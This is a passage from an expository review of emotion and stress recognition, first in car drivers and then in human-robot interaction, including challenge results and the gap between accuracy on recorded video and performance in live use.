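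For a finer measure in the 2005 study, two coders watched videos of 16 drives and counted stops, turns, head movements and changes of gaze second by second. On average, skin conductance tracked these counts more closely than heart rate variability or heart rate did. In the drive the researchers use as an example, the correlation was 0.47 for skin conductance and 0.30 for heart rate. These correlations are moderate, and many of the counted events were themselves movements. Later work such as *Personalized Driver Stress Detection with Multi-task Neural Networks using Physiological Signals* (2017) uses only heart rate and skin conductance, which a wristband can record.

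Healey (2008) publicly released the recordings from *Stress Recognition in Automobile Drivers*, but not the study's stress ratings. Researchers who reuse the recordings mostly have to label them by road segment again, so a very high accuracy on this dataset probably means that a system can distinguish a parked car from one on a city street.

### From the simulator to the road

Most driver-monitoring tests use simulators, because distracting or angering someone in real traffic is dangerous. *Driver Distraction Using Visual-Based Sensors and Algorithms* points out that simulators carry no real danger, which can give drivers a false sense of safety, and that crude simulators may lead people to drive unrealistically.

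The clearest figure for the loss in accuracy comes from research on recognising distraction. *On Transferability of Driver Observation Models* describes a video network trained on a large simulator dataset and then tested on seven people doing distracting activities in a real automated car. Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 46.6%. The researchers had designed the real recordings to match the simulator dataset, so differences in the activities recorded are unlikely to explain much of the 39-point drop. Seven people is a small sample, but an emotion system might well lose as much accuracy, because annoyance is harder to see than an activity such as holding a phone.

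Heart rate seems to be less affected by the setting. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, a meta-analysis, found that stress affected heart rate by a similar amount in simulators and in real vehicles. However, the effects varied widely within each setting, and the simulator and real-vehicle studies may have used different stressors, so the similar averages could be partly a coincidence. They also don't show that a classifier trained in a simulator would work in a car. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) used the same hazard in both settings. A gym ball one metre across crossed the road in front of 41 drivers, in a simulator and in a real car on a test track.

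Simulator studies can have problems too. In *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025), every participant first drove freely, then faced stressors such as a delivery van that kept stopping in front of them, and then recovered. The fixed order gives each person a baseline, but slow drift in the body signals could help a system tell the phases apart, as in the experiment with sounds.

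### What a camera in the car can see

It is difficult to film a face in a car. An infrared camera can record the driver in the dark, but its images differ from the daylight photographs used to train most face systems. Sunglasses hide the eyes and part of the muscle that raises the cheeks (AU6). Drivers turn their heads at junctions, just when something stressful may be happening, and rough roads shake the camera. Liu and colleagues, who filmed nine drivers for four months, used only stretches of driving in which software could read the face in more than 70% of the frames.

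In *VEmotion*, Bethge and colleagues (2021) tested software that recognises emotions from faces on ordinary journeys. Twelve people drove their own cars to destinations they chose, with a phone fixed to the windscreen. Every 60 seconds the phone beeped and the driver said aloud which emotion they felt. Drivers called themselves neutral in 64% of the recorded moments, happy in 32% and angry in 1.4%.

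Microsoft's face software matched the drivers' answers 56% of the time, while always answering "neutral" would have matched them 64% of the time. According to the detailed results reprinted in *Machine Learning Systems for Human Emotional States* (Bethge, 2023), the software found no face in 13% of the neutral moments and 33% of the surprised ones. More often, it found a face but labelled the emotion as neutral. It did this in 82% of the happy moments and 71% of the angry ones, and it didn't label any angry moment as angry.

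Many drivers' faces probably showed very little. Someone driving alone has nobody to smile at, and an audience mattered for the judo winners' smiles too. Feeling unsafe may not show either. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), participants sat in a simulated automated car that took a corner and met a pedestrian, driving either calmly or more dynamically. Facial emotion recognition did not detect when participants felt unsafe.

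The usual emotion categories also suit driving badly. *Towards Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2019) uses joy, insecurity, annoyance, relaxation and boredom, because words such as "fear" are too strong for what people normally feel in a car. Newer datasets are designed for the cabin, such as *InCarEmo* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology made with the Chinese car maker SERES. It covers both emotion and the monitoring of the driver's state, using several kinds of signal. Such data can make training images more like those from a real car, but they can't help much with a driver whose face doesn't move.

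### Predicting emotion from speed, traffic and weather

Since drivers' faces show little of what they feel, some researchers ignore the face and predict emotion from the situation. The VEmotion app uses the phone's location to work out the car's speed and acceleration, the type of road, the traffic and the weather. It also uses the time of day and the driver's age and mood before setting off. A classifier then learns which emotions drivers report in which conditions.

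*Technical Design Space Analysis for Unobtrusive Driver Emotion Assessment Using Multi-Domain Context* (2023) is a follow-up that adds sound and a camera that films the road. It covers 27 drivers and about 11 hours of driving. The table gives the accuracy of each approach, measured against the drivers' own reports.

| Test | Always "neutral" | Face software | Driving context |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEmotion, other parts of the same drives in training | 64% | 56% | 72% |
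| VEmotion, new drivers | About 64% | 59% | 64% |
| Follow-up study, new drivers | About 55% | 55% | 59% |

The published gains over recognition from the face, 29% and 8.5% for VEmotion and 7% for the follow-up, are relative improvements, equal to about 16, 5 and 4 percentage points respectively.

In all three tests, context predicts emotion better than the face does, but on new drivers it is hardly better than always answering "neutral". The 72% accuracy probably owes a lot to the classifier recognising the trip. Weather, time of day, age and earlier mood barely change during a 16-minute drive, so together they identify the trip, and the classifier can repeat the emotion the driver reported most often in the training part of the data.

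In the follow-up study, information derived from the phone's location reached 57% by itself, so the camera and microphone added only two points. The context system found more of the less common emotions, with an average recall of 0.29 across the emotion categories, compared with 0.17 for the face software. But its weighted F1 was slightly lower, at 0.45 against 0.47, and accuracy varied so much between drivers (a standard deviation of about 15 points) that a four-point lead is weak evidence.

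Speed was among the most useful signals in both studies. This fits a study of naturalistic driving by Tavakoli, Lai and colleagues (2022), *How are Drivers' Stress Levels and Emotions Associated with the Driving Context?*, which found more positive expressions and fewer abrupt rises in heart rate at the higher speeds typical of highways.

Liu and colleagues collected far more data, 676 hours on public roads, mostly around Stuttgart. They predicted emotion from steering, braking, acceleration and the traffic ahead. For each ten-minute stretch, the system classified each emotion as above or below that driver's usual level, so guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5. The system scored around 0.7 for drivers in the training data and 0.6 for new ones.

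However, the labels in this study came from Affectiva's face software instead of the drivers' reports, so the scores measure how well the car's signals predict the software's output. Affectiva tuned its software on recordings from inside cars, so it may work better than Microsoft's did in VEmotion. But if it also labels most happy drivers as neutral, a system trained on its output will learn to do the same.

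Driving context may be more useful for predicting how people tend to feel on a road than for detecting an individual driver's emotion at a given moment. Bethge's thesis includes a navigation program that predicts how people will feel on each stretch of road and uses the predictions to choose a route. In a study, participants who did not know which route was which reported more positive valence after the predicted "happy" route.

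### Why most anger alarms would be false

Suppose a driver is angry in 1% of driving minutes, slightly less than the 1.4% in VEmotion. A detector checks every minute with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which is far better than any system in the table. Over 10,000 minutes:

- The driver is angry for 100 minutes, and the detector raises 90 correct alarms.
- The driver is not angry for 9,900 minutes, and the detector raises 495 false alarms.
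- Precision is 90 / (90 + 495), or about 15%.

Someone who drives for an hour a day would get about three false alarms a day and one correct alarm every two days. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

VEmotion's context classifier was much further from being useful. It detected 9% of the angry moments and, judging by its rounded error rates, only about one in eight of its "angry" outputs was correct.

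The result depends heavily on what counts as anger. In the follow-up study, anger made up 6.9% of the data, partly because the researchers counted "annoyed" and "frustrated" as anger. At that base rate, 57% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, but many of those alarms would be for mild irritation, which is probably less dangerous than rage.

Healey and Picard suggested using their stress measure only for tasks such as managing calls and music, partly because it lags one to three minutes behind the driver's stress. They describe a flight-task simulation in which a system monitored people's workload through body signals and switched off two subtasks when the load was high, and errors fell by 33%. If a similar system in a car mistook a calm driver for a stressed one, diverting a call to voicemail would do little harm, but repeatedly telling the driver to calm down might cause the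 anger it was meant to prevent.

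## Recognising emotions in interaction with robots

A robot can affect a person's emotions even more than a car can, because it talks to people, hands them things and plays games with them, and any of these actions can change their next expression. Developers mostly want robots to recognise how a person feels, whether they are engaged, and whether they have noticed the robot make a mistake.

### What changes when the observer is a robot

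A robot's camera moves whenever the robot turns its head or drives off, and the person may walk around it, whereas a car's camera and driver both stay in place. *On-the-fly Detection of User Engagement Decrease in Spontaneous Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a system that detects falling engagement when people approach a robot of their own accord. While the robot's head is moving, the system can't measure the person's facial features and has to rely on other signals. The system reached 78% accuracy and an AUC of 0.87. *Are you still with me?* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.88 for detecting a loss of engagement from the robot's own viewpoint. A small robot also films faces from below, an angle that is probably rare in the photographs used to train most face systems.

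Robots also have little time to recognise an emotion. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, had a robot film people for about five seconds after it made a mistake and send the clip to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from 2025, which described their emotions. This took another 6.8 seconds, so the description arrived about 12 seconds after the mistake. In a field study of a coffee-making robot, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, found that people's first visible reaction to an error lasted 9.5 seconds on average. A robot that took 12 seconds would often respond to an expression that had already gone. Hong and colleagues avoided the problem by having the robot use the description only at its next delivery.

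Developers can also write the replies in advance. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) describes a conversation in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, had eight versions of each question and chose one to suit the last emotion its software had recognised. The researchers prepared the versions beforehand because generating them live would have caused unacceptable delays.

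### Two early studies of children with autism

Many children with autism enjoy playing with robots, and therapists use robots to help them practise social skills. In 2018, a therapist usually had to operate the robot by hand, because it could not tell how the child was responding.

Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*, tried to automate this judgement. They recorded 35 children aged 3 to 13, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia, each in one 25-minute therapy session with a NAO. Five experts watched the recordings and rated valence, arousal and engagement from -1 to 1. The researchers then trained a network on video, sound and wristband signals, with separate layers for each culture, gender and child. The network's agreement with the experts' ratings averaged 0.59, where 1 is perfect, and the experts' agreement with one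 another was 0.55. The personalised network did significantly better than a shared one on all three ratings for 15 of the 35 children.

The network was not better than the experts, because its score of 0.59 came from a comparison with the average of their five ratings, on which a perfect system would have scored roughly 0.93. The score is also too high an estimate for a new session, because the network was tested on random parts of the session it had trained on. Rudovic and colleagues analysed recordings from a background camera afterwards, and left new children, repeat sessions and the robot's own viewpoint to later work.

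In *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions*, Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) studied engagement over a month. Seven children with autism, aged three to seven, kept a robot called Kiwi at home and played maths games on a tablet while it gave feedback. Annotators marked when each child was engaged. About 21 hours of recordings were usable.

The AUC was about 0.9 regardless of how the researchers trained the system, but the share of disengaged moments it detected depended heavily on the training data.

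| Training data | Disengagement found |
|---|---|
| Random parts of all the children's recordings | 82% |
| Other children's recordings | 61% |
| The early part of the same child's recordings | 45% |

Only the last two versions are possible in practice, since a random sample includes moments that haven't happened yet. A child's own early recordings were probably a poor guide because they contained little disengagement. One child was engaged for 82% of the first tenth of the recordings and 19% of the last tenth.

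Conditions in the homes also caused problems. Parents turned the camera towards the floor, siblings joined in, and the microphone picked up televisions and lawn mowers. Face tracking was unreliable in 38% of the frames.

Jain and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if Kiwi had prompted the child whenever the predicted probability of engagement averaged less than 0.35 over three seconds. Kiwi would have responded to 73% of the disengaged stretches that lasted more than 9.5 seconds, but it would also have interrupted 15% of the engaged stretches. A quarter of the disengaged stretches were longer than 9.5 seconds, and there were about as many engaged stretches as disengaged ones, because the two alternate. So for every 100 stretches of each kind, Kiwi would have responded to about 18 long disengaged stretches and interrupted 15 engaged ones. Kiwi never used the system, so it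 is unknown how the children would have reacted to the interruptions.

### Recent challenges on engagement and robot errors

MultiMediate, a yearly competition on social behaviour, added children playing with a robot in 2026. Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture*. For conversations between adults, the best average CCC was 0.74. For the play sessions, systems had to classify social play, from solitary to cooperative, and task engagement, such as goal-oriented or aimless. With a robot, the best Cohen's kappa was 0.46 for social play and 0.58 for task engagement. The organisers treat kappa and CCC as comparable because both run from -1 to 1, but kappa measures agreement on exact categories, while CCC measures closeness on a scale.

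Comparing scores within the play sessions is safer. The winning team scored 0.65 for social engagement when two children played together and 0.46 when a child played with the robot. Children were often silent with the robot, which left less evidence of their engagement. For task engagement, the same team scored 0.48 and 0.51, so the robot's presence did not make both kinds of engagement harder to recognise. The team with the best result on adults reached only 0.23 and 0.24 on the child–robot sessions. All the play scores may overstate performance in ordinary use, because the organisers tested only the frames on which every annotator agreed.

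The ERR@HRI series covers another use of people's reactions, detecting a robot's mistakes. A robot that could do this might correct itself before anyone complained. The table gives the organisers' baseline results for one task from each edition.

| Edition | Recordings | Task | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 employees with a robot well-being coach, over four weeks | Robot mistakes | Macro F1 0.54 |
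| 2025 | 42 people talking to a social robot or a voice assistant | Robot errors | AUC 0.59 |
| 2026 | 45 people filmed by webcam while watching videos | Whether the video shows a failure | Macro F1 0.50 |

Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024), in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, describe their baselines as slightly above chance. In the 2026 edition, always answering "failure" would have given a macro F1 of 0.46. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) report in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* that three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one track. The people studied in 2026 watched recorded failures, with no robot present.

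The 2025 edition shows how much a score can change when a system has to work continuously. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) report that their baseline was 83% accurate on separate three-second windows. Only about 11% of the windows contained an error, so a system that never raised an alarm would have been about 89% accurate. In a simulation of live use, the baseline found 39.5% of the errors and raised 163 false alarms. These figures fit 34 errors found out of 86, so about one alarm in six was correct. If the test conversations were of average length, there was nearly one false alarm a minute.

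#### When people don't show that they noticed

Better models may not improve accuracy if people's faces show little. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, 40 people each had six conversations about recipes with a robot that made scripted mistakes, such as interrupting. They pressed a button whenever they noticed one. The researchers' detector had an AUC of 0.78 on internet clips of obvious confusion but 0.48, no better than guessing, on the conversations. Seventeen people who watched 20 of the exchanges without sound were right 56% of the time, less than the 70% they would have scored by always answering "no mistake".

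Models can score much higher when they are trained on recordings of the user. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 93.5% across 26 people, with each model trained on a single participant. A robot that meets a stranger has no labelled recordings of that person to train on.

Stiber, Khan and colleagues placed a coffee robot in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day, with no experimenter present. They analysed 39 visits by 49 people and 43 errors, some of them planned, such as brewing without a cup. People reacted to all but one of the errors, but they also reacted at other times, so a reaction did not reliably indicate an error. They smiled at 60% of the errors, and they smiled outside errors in 62% of the visits. Shocked expressions were more informative, occurring at 23% of errors and outside errors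 in 3% of visits, as were grimaces, at 21% and 0%, but a detector that relied on either would miss most errors. These comparisons are approximate because one percentage counts errors and the other counts visits.

Reactions also came late, on average 18.8 seconds after an attentive person could have noticed the error. The delays varied widely because some people were looking at their phones.

### Why accuracy on recorded video does not predict accuracy in use

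In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, forty people assembled bags of sweets while a service robot brought the supplies. On some deliveries the robot deliberately stopped too far away, then apologised in words shaped by a model's description of the person's emotion. In one case the model described crossed arms, a slight frown and displeasure, and the robot responded, "I sincerely apologize for the significant delay, and I appreciate your patience".

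Suppose this participant had crossed her arms only because she had nothing to do until the sweets arrived. The robot's solemn apology makes her wonder what has gone wrong, and she frowns. The model again classifies her as displeased, the robot apologises at greater length, and she becomes annoyed. If the model had classified her as waiting, the robot would have handed over the sweets and she might have smiled.

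A test on recorded video can't capture this chain of events, because the second clip is the same whatever the system outputs for the first. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind such tests: the robot only ever meets situations like those in the recordings, and the person's goals stay fixed. It also gives a simple model of how errors accumulate when each one makes the next more likely. If ε is the chance of an error at the start and k is the amount that each error adds to it, the average number of errors in n steps is approximately:

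errors = ε × ((1 + k)ⁿ − 1) / k

In a hypothetical example, a robot with an error rate of 10% on recordings would make an average of 2 errors in 20 readings. If each error raised the error rate for later readings by 5 percentage points, it would make about 3.3. Interaction could also reduce errors, since people may exaggerate their expressions once they realise that a robot responds to them.

Evidence from another field suggests that moving from recordings to live use can reverse which system performs better. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) compares systems that people control with muscle signals. Those calibrated to each user were more accurate on recordings but produced less stable movements in live use.

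A robot can limit the effects of misreading a person by asking before it acts. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that pauses when a person's face or words suggest an error during or just after a movement. It then asks a neutral question, such as whether everything is going according to plan. If the person reports no problem, the system temporarily becomes less sensitive. In a test with 28 people, half of whom used this version, it detected errors faster than a robot that waited for complaints, and participants rated it more favourably. The face model was trained on an assembly task, and the test included an unfamiliar packing task. But a robot with the false alarm rate of the 2025 baseline would ask its question almost every minute.

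### Who is missing from the tests

Many of the tests are very small. *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) compares two versions of a listening robot using five participants, who talked to each version for five minutes. The child–robot test set in MultiMediate has six sessions, so one unusual child could change the ranking.

Most systems are designed for one person at a time. At the coffee machine, groups spoke 68.6 sentences per visit, and people on their own spoke 3.1. Groups explained the robot's errors far more often, but they also talked far more about other things. With groups, a system has to identify who is reacting and whether they are reacting to the robot or to a friend's joke.

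Novelty also affects people's reactions. People filmed the coffee robot in 44% of the visits, but most of the seven who came back stopped filming it. A system trained on first meetings learns from people who are curious and amused, but may later be used with people who are bored. Evidence on how quickly interest fades is mixed, even within the Kiwi study. Jain and colleagues found that engagement fell significantly over the month, whereas *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (2019) reports no significant trend for seven children in the same study. The results may differ because Jain and colleagues divided each child's recordings into tenths, while the earlier analysis apparently went by session.

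Older adults and children are likely users of care and teaching robots, but systems that recognise emotions from faces were trained mostly on younger adults. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) reports that software labelled one participant "happy" 98% of the time with a robot and about 70% of the time with a human. The label alone does not show whether the participant enjoyed the robot more, smiled at it out of politeness, or was misread by the software.

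Few studies measure whether emotion recognition improves the interaction. For example, a child may be engaged without learning. In *Beyond Usability* (2026), researchers took home robots away from some children and let others keep theirs. The children who lost their robots later scored 16.6 on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes, while those who kept them scored 13.3.

Hong and colleagues compared an adaptive robot with a fixed one. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology to the standard one, but they trusted the robot no more when it adapted. The researchers did not measure how fast or how well people finished the task. The preference may not have depended on correct recognition. The model's descriptions matched people's self-reports about equally well whether or not they preferred the adapted apology, and many participants found the apology sincere even when it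 misjudged their mood. A warmer apology might have pleased them just as much without any emotion recognition. Testing this would require a third robot that apologised just as warmly but ignored the person's face.
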